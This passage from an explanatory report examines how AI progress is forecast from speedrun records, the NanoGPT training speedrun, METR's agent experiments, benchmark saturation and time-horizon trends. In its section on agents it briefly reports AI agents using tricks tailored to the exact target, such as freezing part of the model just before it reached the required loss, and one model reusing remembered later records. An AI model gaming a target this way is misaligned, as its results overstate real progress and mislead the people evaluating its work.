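For the first two rows, Erdil and Sevilla fitted the model to the first 10 records in each category and predicted the remaining 1,481 improvements. The model reduced the error by only 4 percent on the first measure, because a few very large improvements dominate that measure and every method missed them. The plain average of the errors fell by 23 percent, and the model beat the forecast of no change in almost every case. In the eight-week test, which started from the 15th to the 45th record of each category, the error fell by about a fifth.

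The model can't predict what Erdil and Sevilla call trend breaks, when a speedrun record that had been improving slowly suddenly starts to improve quickly. Only a few of the 25 categories had one and none clearly had two, so there was too little data to model them. The random term allows for some surprises, since the top of the 95 percent range for the next improvement is about 54 times the bottom. But it treats each surprise as a single event, whereas a trend break changes the pace of the records that follow.

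### The same model on AI benchmarks

Erdil and Sevilla then applied the method to 435 machine-learning benchmarks, using results published up to November 2021. They converted error rates to log-odds (the logarithm of the odds of an error), so that halving a tiny error rate counts as much as halving a moderately small one. On 254 benchmarks with enough records, the model predicted the most recent improvement with an error of 16.93 percent, compared with 24.04 percent for predicting no change. A version in which improvements shrink exponentially did almost as well, at 17.3 percent, so these short series can't establish a power law.

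β was about −0.5 for the benchmarks, which means that improvements shrank much more slowly than in games. Erdil and Sevilla concluded that the benchmarks were far from saturation, because scores showed no sign of slowing as they neared a floor. They also concluded that an improvement ten times larger than recent ones should happen at most about once in fifty.

The first conclusion, about how much room was left for improvement, is easy to misread as a forecast of how long that room would last. On ARC-AGI-3, the 2026 test of unfamiliar games, the best score on the Standard harness rose from under 1 percent to over 60 percent in three steps, in under six months. In log-odds, each step is 11 to 13 times the median that the 2021 fit gives for a benchmark's first three improvements. This comparison is this report's own calculation. It may overstate the steps by skipping small records in between,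 and ARC-AGI-3 is an unusually fast case. Systems had plenty of room to improve, but the sizes of improvements up to 2021 were a poor guide to how fast they would improve on this test.

### From 45 minutes to under 90 seconds

The best-documented speedrun in AI research is the NanoGPT speedrun, named after a simple program for training language models. Contestants use eight of Nvidia's H100 chips and race to train a model to a loss of 3.28 on a fixed set of web text. The model has 124 million adjustable numbers, the same as the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, and 3.28 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 27 equally likely pieces. *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024) lists the early records and the rules. Contestants may change almost anything except the text, and must run their program enough times to show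 that it didn't reach the target by luck.

The starting point was a 45-minute run on 28 May 2024. By 16 January 2025 the record was 2.99 minutes, and by March 2026 it was 1.43 minutes, or 86 seconds, after 77 records. The halving time is the number of months divided by the number of halvings:

May 2024 to January 2025: 7.7 months ÷ log₂(45 ÷ 2.99) = 7.7 ÷ 3.9 ≈ 2 months

January 2025 to March 2026: 14 months ÷ log₂(2.99 ÷ 1.43) = 14 ÷ 1.07 ≈ 13 months

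Shorter periods vary even more.

| Period | Record time | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 June to 4 October 2024 | 31.4 to 24.9 minutes | 12 months |
| 4 October to 19 November 2024 | 24.9 to 5.03 minutes | 20 days |
| January to July 2025 | near 3 minutes | almost no progress |
| Three months from July 2025 | 3 minutes to 2 minutes 20 seconds | 8 months |
| The next five months or so, to March 2026 | 2 minutes 20 seconds to 86 seconds | 7 months |
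| March to June 2026 | 86 to 77 seconds | about a year and a half |

The figures for mid-2025 come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, an essay by a leading contributor. A reader replied that people had thought the speedrun was saturated after its first fifteenfold improvement. The last row ends with a claim, which Wang (2026) reported on 11 June, that an automated system from a group called Recursive had trained the model in 77.34 seconds. The previous best was 79.7 seconds.

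The record time kept falling, but not at a constant yearly rate, so people extrapolating accurate data about this fixed task could reach very different forecasts. A forecaster in January 2025 who extended the two-month halving time would have expected a record of little more than one second by March 2026. Someone who extended the flat trend of the months before July 2025 would have expected about three minutes.

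### Who made the records, and what they cost

In April 2026 METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, classified all 77 records by where their ideas came from, with the help of an AI coding tool. It counted 36 contributors. Ideas that they imported unchanged from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster. Record 12, for example, cut the time by 30 percent, mainly by switching to a newly released software library. Ideas they adapted gave a further factor of 3.0, and inventions made for the speedrun gave a factor of 1.6.

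Only one of the first 20 records came from an invention: Muon, a method for adjusting a model's numbers during training, which developers later used to train much larger models such as Kimi K2. A third of the later records came from inventions. The two-month halving time therefore mostly reflects how quickly people could combine the field's existing ideas in one program. Progress slowed once they had used up those ideas and had to find new ones.

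METR estimated the cost of this work in July. It asked two people who had made 25 of the 82 records up to April how long six of those records had taken. They estimated 142 hours in total, for a combined improvement of 9.8 percent. METR also had an AI model estimate the hours behind every record from the changes in the code, then raised those estimates by 58 percent because they were too low for the six records. Its final estimate was about 16 hours of work for each further 1 percent improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. Before record 19, in January 2025, a 1 percent improvement had cost about $200.

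If each 1 percent cut takes 16 hours of work, halving the record time takes 69 successive cuts, or about 1,100 hours. METR's total is about 1,650 hours, with roughly 330 before record 19 and 1,300 in the fifteen months after it. People therefore worked about twice as many hours a month in the later period, but the record fell much more slowly.

METR found that the hours of work needed to cut the record by a further 1 percent hardly changed as the record fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, and that the average size of an improvement did not change either. In video games, by contrast, the power law would make the 76th improvement less than a third the size of the 20th. If the hours needed per percent are constant over this range, the calendar time the record takes to halve depends on how much people work on it. Doubling their hours would halve that time, and if they stopped working, the record would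 stop falling. METR doubts that the hours needed per percent would stay constant over a wider range.

METR's dollar figure is very uncertain. It excludes the roughly 500 hours that one of the two contributors spent over the year thinking and chatting about ideas, the work behind the papers that contestants borrowed from, and much of what other people tried without success. Both contributors said they spent most of their time on ideas that failed. Each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, a small part of the cost, and one told METR that the bottleneck was ideas.

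### What AI agents have added

An AI agent is a system that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each step. Four of the 77 records credit an agent together with a human. *Aster* (2026) describes how one agent cut the time from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds, mostly by improving how the program uses the chips' memory, and lists gains of 1.3 and 0.9 percent for two earlier systems. The fourth system, Station, found a setting that had had no effect on the program for months without anyone noticing. METR judged all four contributions fairly shallow, but no shallower than a small random sample of recent human ones. Nobody has published how much the agents' runs cost or how many failed.

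To compare agents with people, METR proposed the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a human achieve the same improvement. Agents tend to find easy gains quickly and then stall, while people keep improving at a steadier rate, so the agent achieves more on budgets below the horizon and the human achieves more on budgets above it.

METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a record of 85.56 seconds. Each agent could use 32 chips for five days. The apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise when METR re-ran their programs. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real gain of about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent, comparable to the gain from one or two human records.

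The horizons depend heavily on what one assumes about the cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of 1 percent | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

The speedrun's maintainer thought only about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's belonged in the official program. Some of the rest came from tricks tailored to the exact target, such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the required loss. METR discarded earlier runs that started from the five-minute record of November 2024, because Opus 4.7 openly applied improvements it remembered from later records. The agents in the main runs showed no knowledge of records set after their starting point.

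These results concern agents working alone on general instructions. If Recursive's 77.34 seconds stands, a specialised system has cut the time by 3 percent, twice the cut Opus 4.8 made in METR's test. METR also didn't measure how much faster people work with an agent's help, which could matter more.

The speedrun has a separate track in which contestants may change little more than the optimizer, the rule that adjusts the model's numbers after each batch of text. The score is the number of adjustments, called steps, needed to reach the target, rather than the time. The AI company Prime Intellect reported in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) that two agents had made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks. The better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. But the agents relied on methods that people had recently posted to the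 same contest. When the company required the agents to come up with new ideas, they couldn't improve on the baseline.

People then moved ahead again. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 further runs by 18 models, some lasting up to eight days. Claude Fable 5 ranks first in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* with 2,726 steps, which closed 81.7 percent of the gap between the starting program and the human record. That percentage implies a human record of about 2,600 steps, so the standard the agents had beaten in May was well out of date.

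### Comparison with other estimates of efficiency

The speedrun began with a program from 2024 that already included several years of progress since GPT-2. METR cites two analyses that go back to 2019, by the economist Parker Whitfill and by Hans Gundlach, whose experiments on small models the previous section described. Both conclude that the computing needed for a GPT-2-level result has fallen by a factor of about 1.6 to 1.7 a year. Their estimates of the total gain differ more, with Whitfill estimating that training on the same hardware has become 707 times faster, including better use of the chips, and Gundlach that the cost has fallen about 75-fold.

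Andrej Karpathy, who wrote the original NanoGPT program, made a simpler comparison in January 2026, which Willison (2026) reproduced. Training the largest GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000 in 2019. Karpathy could train a model that beat its score on 22 tests for about $73, using many ideas from the speedrun. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, partly because hardware became cheaper.

| What fell | Period | Yearly factor |
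|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT record time | May 2024 to January 2025 | about 70 |
| NanoGPT record time | January 2025 to March 2026 | 1.9 |
| Computing for a GPT-2-level result (Gundlach, Whitfill) | since 2019 | 1.6 to 1.7 |
| Money for a GPT-2-level result (Karpathy) | 2019 to 2026 | 2.5 |

Gundlach's figure is consistent with his earlier experiments, which imply a gain for small models of at most about 1.6-fold a year. It is lower than Ho and Besiroglu's 2.7, perhaps because some savings appear only in large training runs and the contest uses a model with 124 million parameters.

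Conversely, some of the speedrun's gains may not carry over to larger models. Jordan calls this objection hard to refute and agrees that some of the methods probably won't scale. He also reports a test in which the October 2024 version trained a model 12 times larger for $233, compared with $576 for Karpathy's baseline, a 2.5-fold reduction. The speedrun's own time had fallen nearly fourfold by then, from 45 minutes to 12, so much but not all of the gain carried over.

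Contestants also tune their programs to the rules. After record 21, the organisers banned a setting that saved about 3 seconds of timed training but required 25 minutes of untimed preparation. They then re-timed the record, which rose from 2.93 to 3.00 minutes. In January 2025 someone reached the target in 2.77 minutes by splitting the text into different pieces, but this didn't count because the rules don't allow changes to the text that the model receives.

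Record times in newer speedruns have shown similar early drops. In *Speedrunning Tabular Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026), contestants cut the time needed to train a model for tabular data from 74.32 minutes to 0.92, an 81-fold gain. *Speedrunning Relational Foundation Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a drop from 41 minutes 20 seconds to 5 minutes 6 seconds in a contest for models that work with relational databases. The winning program scored well above the target at its first scheduled check, and that check took 60 percent of the recorded time, so most of that time was not spent on training.

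## How long AI benchmarks last

Unlike a speedrun, which follows one fixed result for years, each benchmark sets its own standard. Many people think newer benchmarks last a shorter time because AI is progressing faster. They often point to a chart in *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) of the best scores on six popular benchmarks over time. Kiela and colleagues wrote that models used to take decades to pass human performance on a benchmark, but now did so "within just a few years". Models needed more than a decade on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 1998, and less than a year on GLUE, a collection of language tasks from 2018.

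The company Contextual AI updated the chart in 2023 with newer language benchmarks and noted that scientists and publications had used the original to show that progress was accelerating. Our World in Data's *Test scores of the AI relative to human performance* (2024) is a version with twelve benchmarks and data up to 2023. *Dynatask* (2022), a paper about the same testing platform, says that benchmarks have been "saturating with increasing speed".

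### What the chart plots

The benchmarks use different scoring rules, so the chart converts their scores to a common scale:

rescaled score = (score − human score) ÷ |starting score − human score|

The starting score is the best result in the paper that introduced the benchmark. Every line therefore starts at −1 and reaches 0 when a model matches the human score. If the starting score is 60 and the human score is 90, a later model that scores 75 is at −0.5.

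Since all the lines climb the same height, their steepness shows only how many years the climb took, not how far systems had to improve. A benchmark published later can therefore look faster even when progress is steady, as with late starts in games. If systems score 50 percent in 2010 and gain 5 points a year, and people score 90, systems take eight years to reach human level on a benchmark published in 2010. On one published in 2016, they start at 80 percent and take two years, so its line is four times as steep.

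The human score is also a loose standard. Kiela and colleagues refer to "narrow criteria", and the usual human figure for ImageNet comes from one trained annotator.

"Dynabench: Rethinking Benchmarking in NLP" used well-known examples to argue for a new kind of test. Dynabench is a website where people write questions that the best current model gets wrong. It began with language tasks because, according to Meta AI at the launch, rapid saturation was worst in that field. The examples show that some benchmarks had very short lives, but a few famous cases are not enough to estimate how long a typical benchmark lasts.

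Researchers responded to GLUE's quick saturation by building much harder benchmarks, and began to test models with few or no worked examples. Contextual AI describes the resulting curves in the 2023 update as slightly less steep. It also says that SuperGLUE, GLUE's replacement, saturated even faster than GLUE had, whereas *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) cites an earlier paper's figure of within eighteen months. It is therefore unclear which of the two saturated faster, even though they are among the most famous benchmarks.

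### Larger samples

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) collected results on 3,765 benchmarks in language and computer vision from Papers With Code, a website where researchers recorded their scores. Only about half had results from three or more dates. For 654 benchmarks, the records were long enough to sort the curves of scores over time by shape. There were 1,079 curves because some benchmarks use several measures.

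| Shape of the record curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early gains, then little change | 378 | 35% |
| Little change, then a sudden burst | 241 | 22% |

Ott and colleagues concluded that progress on many benchmarks, especially recent ones, quickly levels off, and that progress on a given task is hard to predict. More than a fifth of the curves stayed nearly flat before they jumped, so extrapolating from a flat stretch can miss a later burst of progress.

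A curve can flatten because systems have mastered the task, progress has stalled, researchers have lost interest, or scores have reached the highest level the test allows. The sorting can't separate these cases, because it scales each curve to run from its lowest to its highest recorded score. A benchmark that researchers abandoned at 40 percent can look the same as one they solved at 99 percent. The data are also incomplete. Ott and colleagues checked a sample of papers and estimated that the website had captured only about a third of record-setting results.

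Saturated tests can make progress seem to slow down. Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reported that scores on most of some 50 benchmarks had barely changed in a year. The best accuracy on ImageNet, for example, rose by 0.1 percentage points in 2022, from 91 percent. Vanessa Parli, who helped direct the survey, took this as a sign that the field needed new tests, because there was little left to gain on the old ones.

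Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 language benchmarks and gave saturation a numerical definition that doesn't depend on human scores. They ask whether the gap between the best model and the fifth best is larger than chance would produce. Their index is:

index = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

The standard error is the gap that chance alone would typically produce. The index is 1 if the top five models score the same and falls toward 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above and very high at 0.9 or above.

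The standard error normally depends on the number of questions in the test. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of that number instead, to stop a few huge benchmarks from dominating the results. For a test with 400 questions on which the best model scores 90 percent and the fifth best 86, the index is 0.86 if the test counts as having 20 questions and 0.05 if it counts as having 400. When they checked their results using the full number of questions, the ranking of benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18 percent of benchmarks stayed in the same category.

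With the square-root rule, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, including 14 with very high saturation. I trust the ranking of benchmarks more than this count. The index also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so a test that every model does badly on can count as saturated. If the best model scores 3 percent on a 400-question test and the fifth best scores 1 percent, the index is 0.81. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this case and call it stagnation, but the index doesn't distinguish it from success.

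Among benchmarks less than two years old, 42.9 percent were saturated, compared with 54.5 percent of those more than five years old. This difference was not statistically significant on its own. In a model that included all the features, age and the number of questions were the most consistent predictors. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the index, since more questions reduce the standard error, which lowers the index for the same gap.

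Keeping test questions private seemed to make no difference to saturation, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks had private questions, so the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Private questions should help, because models can memorise public ones that end up in their training text. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age.

These figures show how many benchmarks of each age were saturated when the researchers checked. To measure lifetimes, we would also need the date each one became saturated. In a single snapshot, older benchmarks are also the ones launched earlier, so the figures can't separate the effect of age from the effect of launching when progress was slower.

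### FrontierMath and other recent benchmarks

The most striking recent case is Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems that the research group Epoch AI released in July 2025. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) reported a best score of 6.3 percent that month, and zero for most leading models. Later results come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and from the data site LLM Reference. The 97.6 percent in the last row is OpenAI's figure, as given in noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI's own *GPT-6 Astra* rounds it to 98.

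| Date | Model | Score | Problem set |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3% | original |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | original |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | original |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 39.6% | original |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | corrected |

Tier 4 went from nearly unsolved to nearly finished in about 14 months, but the test conditions changed during that time. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit on text per problem tenfold, because more and more models were reaching it. In January 2026 Epoch AI also corrected two problems and adjusted earlier scores.

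In May 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review was finding fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The largest change came in June, when a new version, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed 7, which left 43, two of them public.

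The correction alone could have raised GPT-5.5 Pro's score from 39.6 to 76 percent, without any improvement in the model. It solved 19 of the 48 private problems in the original set. If it had solved the same 19 in the new set and also the 12 corrected ones, it would have had 31 of 41. So the jump from 39.6 to 97.6 percent between April and September greatly overstates how much models improved. The rise over the whole period is still large, since scores had already increased sixfold on the original set.

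The errors had probably also made Tier 4 look harder than it was. If all 19 faulty problems had wrong answers on file, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 62 percent on the original 50. Wrong answers in the key would have made progress seem to stall well below 100 percent.

Another concern is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has 28 of the 48 original private problems, with solutions. The results for GPT-5.4 Pro give no sign that this access helped. The model solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI had and 55 percent of those Epoch AI had kept back, though with so few problems the difference may be due to chance.

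SWE-bench Verified shows how a benchmark can end without being solved. Models must fix real software faults, and automatic tests check each fix. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped relying on it in February 2026. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, OpenAI had audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 percent of those had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, so a model that fixed every fault correctly might have scored no more than about 84 percent. Akhtar and colleagues cite this audit as an example of a plateau caused by the test rather than the models. OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the problems in training, which can raise scores, so a score near the top could come from skill, memory or both.

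Benchmarks of similar age can last very different lengths of time. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from many fields, came out about six months before Tier 4. As noze points out, the model that nearly finished Tier 4 came last on this exam in OpenAI's tables for GPT-6 Astra.

The ARC-AGI puzzles lasted longer. Akhtar and colleagues name them as a benchmark that stayed unsaturated despite years of exposure, but that is no longer true of the first version, from 2019. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5 percent on it in July 2026, according to ARC Prize. By then, the benchmark's designers had already released ARC-AGI-2 in 2025 and the interactive ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. The gap between versions shrank from six years to one, but it depends on when the designers chose to replace a test as well as on how fast systems improved.

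### Benchmarks that are still unsolved

Censoring affects any list of solved benchmarks, as it does the game records. A chart of benchmarks on which AI had reached human level by 2021 could include one from 1998 that took 23 years, but one from 2018 only if it took three years or less. Such a chart would therefore tend to show shorter times for newer benchmarks even if nothing had changed.

A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a benchmark is equally likely to last any length of time from 1 to 6 years, whatever its launch date, so the true average is 3.5 years. Suppose also that we look only at the benchmarks that have finished by the end of 2026.

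| Launched at the start of | Longest life one could have seen | Share finished | Average life of the finished ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 6 years | 100% | 3.5 years |
| 2022 | 5 years | 80% | 3 years |
| 2023 | 4 years | 60% | 2.5 years |
| 2024 | 3 years | 40% | 2 years |
| 2025 | 2 years | 20% | 1.5 years |
| 2026 | 1 year | 0% | none finished |

The average life of solved benchmarks falls by half a year with each launch year, even though benchmarks are not being solved any faster. The average falls because it leaves out the benchmarks that are still unsolved, which are shown in the third column. Four out of five benchmarks from 2025 are unsolved, and these will last longer than the ones from that year that have already been solved.

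The standard way to account for benchmarks that are still unsolved is survival analysis, which medical researchers use when a study ends before every patient has had the event it tracks. An unsolved benchmark released at the start of 2024 counts as having lasted at least three years. For each year after release, the method calculates what share of the benchmarks still unsolved at the start of that year were solved during it. Each benchmark is included only for the years in which it could be observed.

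Suppose 100 benchmarks come out at the start of each year from 2021 to 2026, with the same lives as before. Nothing finishes in its first year. The rest of the calculation looks like this:

| Year of life | Unsolved at the start of it | Solved during it | Share solved | Estimated share surviving to the end of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 500 | 100 | 20% | 80% |
| Third | 320 | 80 | 25% | 60% |
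| Fourth | 180 | 60 | 33% | 40% |
| Fifth | 80 | 40 | 50% | 20% |
| Sixth | 20 | 20 | 100% | 0% |

Each figure in the last column is the figure above it multiplied by the share of benchmarks that remained unsolved through that year. For example, 80 percent are still unsolved after the second year, and three quarters of those are still unsolved after the third, which makes 60 percent. The result matches the true distribution of benchmark lifespans, which average 3.5 years. Averaging only the 300 solved benchmarks would have given 2.8 years.

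Comparing benchmarks from different launch years at the same age can show whether newer ones are finished sooner. In the example, 20 percent of the 2021 benchmarks and 20 percent of the 2025 benchmarks finished in their second year. If 40 percent of the 2025 group had finished by that age, that would be evidence that newer benchmarks don't last as long.

Akhtar and colleagues' figures can't provide this comparison, but they differ from the example. If benchmarks lasted as long as the example assumes, about 5 percent of those under two years old would be saturated, and over 90 percent of those more than five years old. The actual shares, 42.9 and 54.5 percent, are much closer together. Newer benchmarks may saturate sooner, or the old benchmarks in the sample may be unusually durable, because the study required up-to-date results and, for benchmarks it took from companies' reports, mentions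 in at least five reports. The index may also count some young benchmarks as saturated because all the models do badly on them.

Survival analysis also has requirements that benchmark records often don't meet. It needs a clear definition of "solved", but models can match the human score years before or after they reach the benchmark's ceiling or the benchmark stops separating them. It also assumes that benchmarks whose records stop early would have been solved at the same rate as the others. But researchers may well abandon a benchmark because it is faulty, as happened with SWE-bench Verified, or because it is too hard to be interesting. Ott and colleagues had trouble telling which benchmarks were abandoned. They counted the most in 2021, but warned that this was probably in part because their data ended soon after, so they couldn't distinguish a benchmark that was between results from one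 that would never get another.

### How designers choose the difficulty

Even complete records would have another bias, because designers choose how hard a benchmark is by looking at current systems. A test that every model passes or every model fails can't tell them apart. Esposito and Zhang put this into a formula in which the information from a question is greatest when its difficulty equals the ability of the best systems:

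information from a question = φ(difficulty − ability of the best systems) × (1 − exposure)

Here φ is a curve with its peak at zero, and exposure runs from 0 to 1 depending on how well developers or their models already know the question. As systems improve, once-useful questions become too easy, and designers have to write harder ones. The formula is an assumption about how tests work. Esposito and Zhang have not fitted it to benchmark data, but it describes the designers' incentives well.

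If designers aim just beyond current systems, a benchmark's life depends on how far beyond they aim:

life of a benchmark = distance from current systems to the standard ÷ yearly progress

If systems gain 2 points a year on some scale of difficulty, a benchmark set 6 points beyond them lasts three years, and one set 3 points beyond lasts a year and a half. If progress doubled in speed and designers set benchmarks twice as far ahead, lifetimes would stay the same. A change in lifetimes therefore can't show a change in the speed of progress unless we also know how the distance changed. Designers often misjudge that distance. The GLUE paper, for example, described solving the benchmark as beyond the methods of the time.

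As AI systems improve, designers may also find it harder to make benchmarks well beyond the systems' current abilities, because fewer people can write the questions. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises faster and faster with its difficulty. If they are right, a shortage of experts might shorten the time that benchmarks last.

Some benchmarks go further and, like Humanity's Last Exam, exclude questions that leading models could already answer. This lowers the starting score without making the subject harder. Suppose a system can answer 600 of 1,000 possible questions, and the designers keep only the other 400. The system scores zero on the new test. A better system that can answer 800 of the original 1,000, including the same 600, scores 50 percent. On the full set of questions, the improvement would be from 60 to 80 percent.

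Kiela and colleagues' results on tests of logical inference show the size of this effect. The best systems scored over 90 percent on two older tests, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For a newer version, people wrote examples to fool strong models, and the best systems couldn't get above 50 percent on its later rounds.

The successor to Tier 4 also begins with problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes a test of 68 mathematical conjectures, which Bloom chose for interest and difficulty from 652 that were still open in August 2026. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3 percent) with a budget of $300 per problem. The human score on the day of selection was zero by definition, so Astra was above human level on Kiela's scale from the start.

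Comparing this benchmark's eventual lifespan with Tier 4's would require knowing how much harder it is than Tier 4. Indices that combine many benchmarks are meant to measure such differences in difficulty by placing tests and models on one scale.

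## Extending trend lines: time horizons and capability indices

METR builds a common scale of difficulty by timing people on each task, and Epoch AI builds one by inferring difficulty from AI models' scores. Both methods produce a series of numbers covering several years, which people extend to estimate when AI will reach standards it hasn't yet met.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent, where length is the time a skilled person needs. The model itself usually finishes much faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest is identifying which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds, and one of the longest is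 making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast, which takes eight hours.

METR first timed people on the tasks. It hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, recorded more than 800 attempts, and took the geometric mean of the successful times for each task. (The geometric mean of one hour and four hours is two hours.) Researchers estimated times for 21 tasks that had no usable human time. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure.

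The next step is to fit a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a human, h is the model's 50 percent horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of task length, so doubling the length of a task always cuts the odds of success by the same factor.

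Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons. If the ratio is five, β is about 0.86, and a model with a one-hour horizon has these chances:

| Human time for the task | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 2.4 minutes | 94% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |
| 25 hours | 6% |

A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that people can hand over any task shorter than an hour. METR (2026) points out that some work is only worth automating at a success rate of 98 percent or more. On this curve, that requirement limits the model to tasks of about 40 seconds. The curve also averages very uneven results. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier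 AI Models*.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of the horizon against release date for the best models of their time and fit a straight line. GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and OpenAI's o3 had one of about 110 minutes in 2025. Across these models and those released between them, the fitted horizon doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days.

Kwa and colleagues trust this slope more than any single model's horizon. If the tasks are unusually easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too long, but the slope stays roughly the same.

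### From five hours to a working month

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) expanded the task set to 228 tasks, and the doubling time now depends heavily on which models the trend line includes. The last column below extends each line to a horizon of 167 hours, a working month. Kwa and colleagues chose this standard partly because new employees start to produce value after about a month.

| Models included | Doubling time | Growth per year | Horizon reaches 167 hours |
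|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | July 2028 |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | September 2027 |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | February 2027 |

The dates are simple arithmetic, not METR's forecasts. They start from Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, which had a horizon of 320 minutes:

doublings needed = log₂(10,020 minutes ÷ 320 minutes) ≈ 5

Five doublings take about 440 days at the fastest rate and 976 at the slowest.

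The starting value of 320 minutes predates a correction that METR made in March 2026. METR's software had included a term that made the success curves too shallow, which lengthened the horizons of the strongest models. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that removing the term shortened recent horizons by up to 20 percent. If Opus 4.5's horizon fell by the full 20 percent, it would take 5.3 doublings to reach a working month, which adds about one month at the fastest rate and two at the slowest. The correction would probably also lengthen the recent doubling times a little, because it tended to raise the horizons of weak models. The choice of window makes a much larger difference, 17 months.

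Neither the long nor the short window is clearly right. The long window includes more models but averages over periods that may have had different growth rates. The short one is more recent but depends on few models and is sensitive to the choice of tasks. With METR's old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, or tenfold growth a year. Switching to the new tasks made the line steeper even though the models hadn't changed, because it lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent. The two sets of tasks overlap a great deal, and METR thinks the new one is better.

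Measurements from early 2026 were closer to the fast line. METR estimated a horizon of just under 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Globaia, a secondary site, reports that the longest measured horizon was roughly 17 hours in April. Starting from Opus 4.5, the slow line gives about 9 hours for mid-April and the fast line about 16. In the essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee calculated that the trend from 2019 to 2025 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the *end* of 2026.

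### One scale for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) doesn't need human times. Ho and colleagues describe the method behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D, and assume that the score depends on the gap between them:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50 percent on a benchmark when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α is high if a benchmark's questions are about equally hard, because scores rise quickly once models reach that level.

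Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 2, and their difficulties are 0 and 2. Three models would then score as follows:

| Model | Capability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 50% | 2% |
| B | 1 | 88% | 12% |
| C | 2 | 98% | 50% |

Only the scores are known in practice, so a computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce them. Models A and C can go on the same scale even if nobody tested them on the same benchmark, as long as models like B were tested on both A's benchmark and C's. Only differences between capability and difficulty affect the scores, so the numbers have no natural zero or unit. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a language benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

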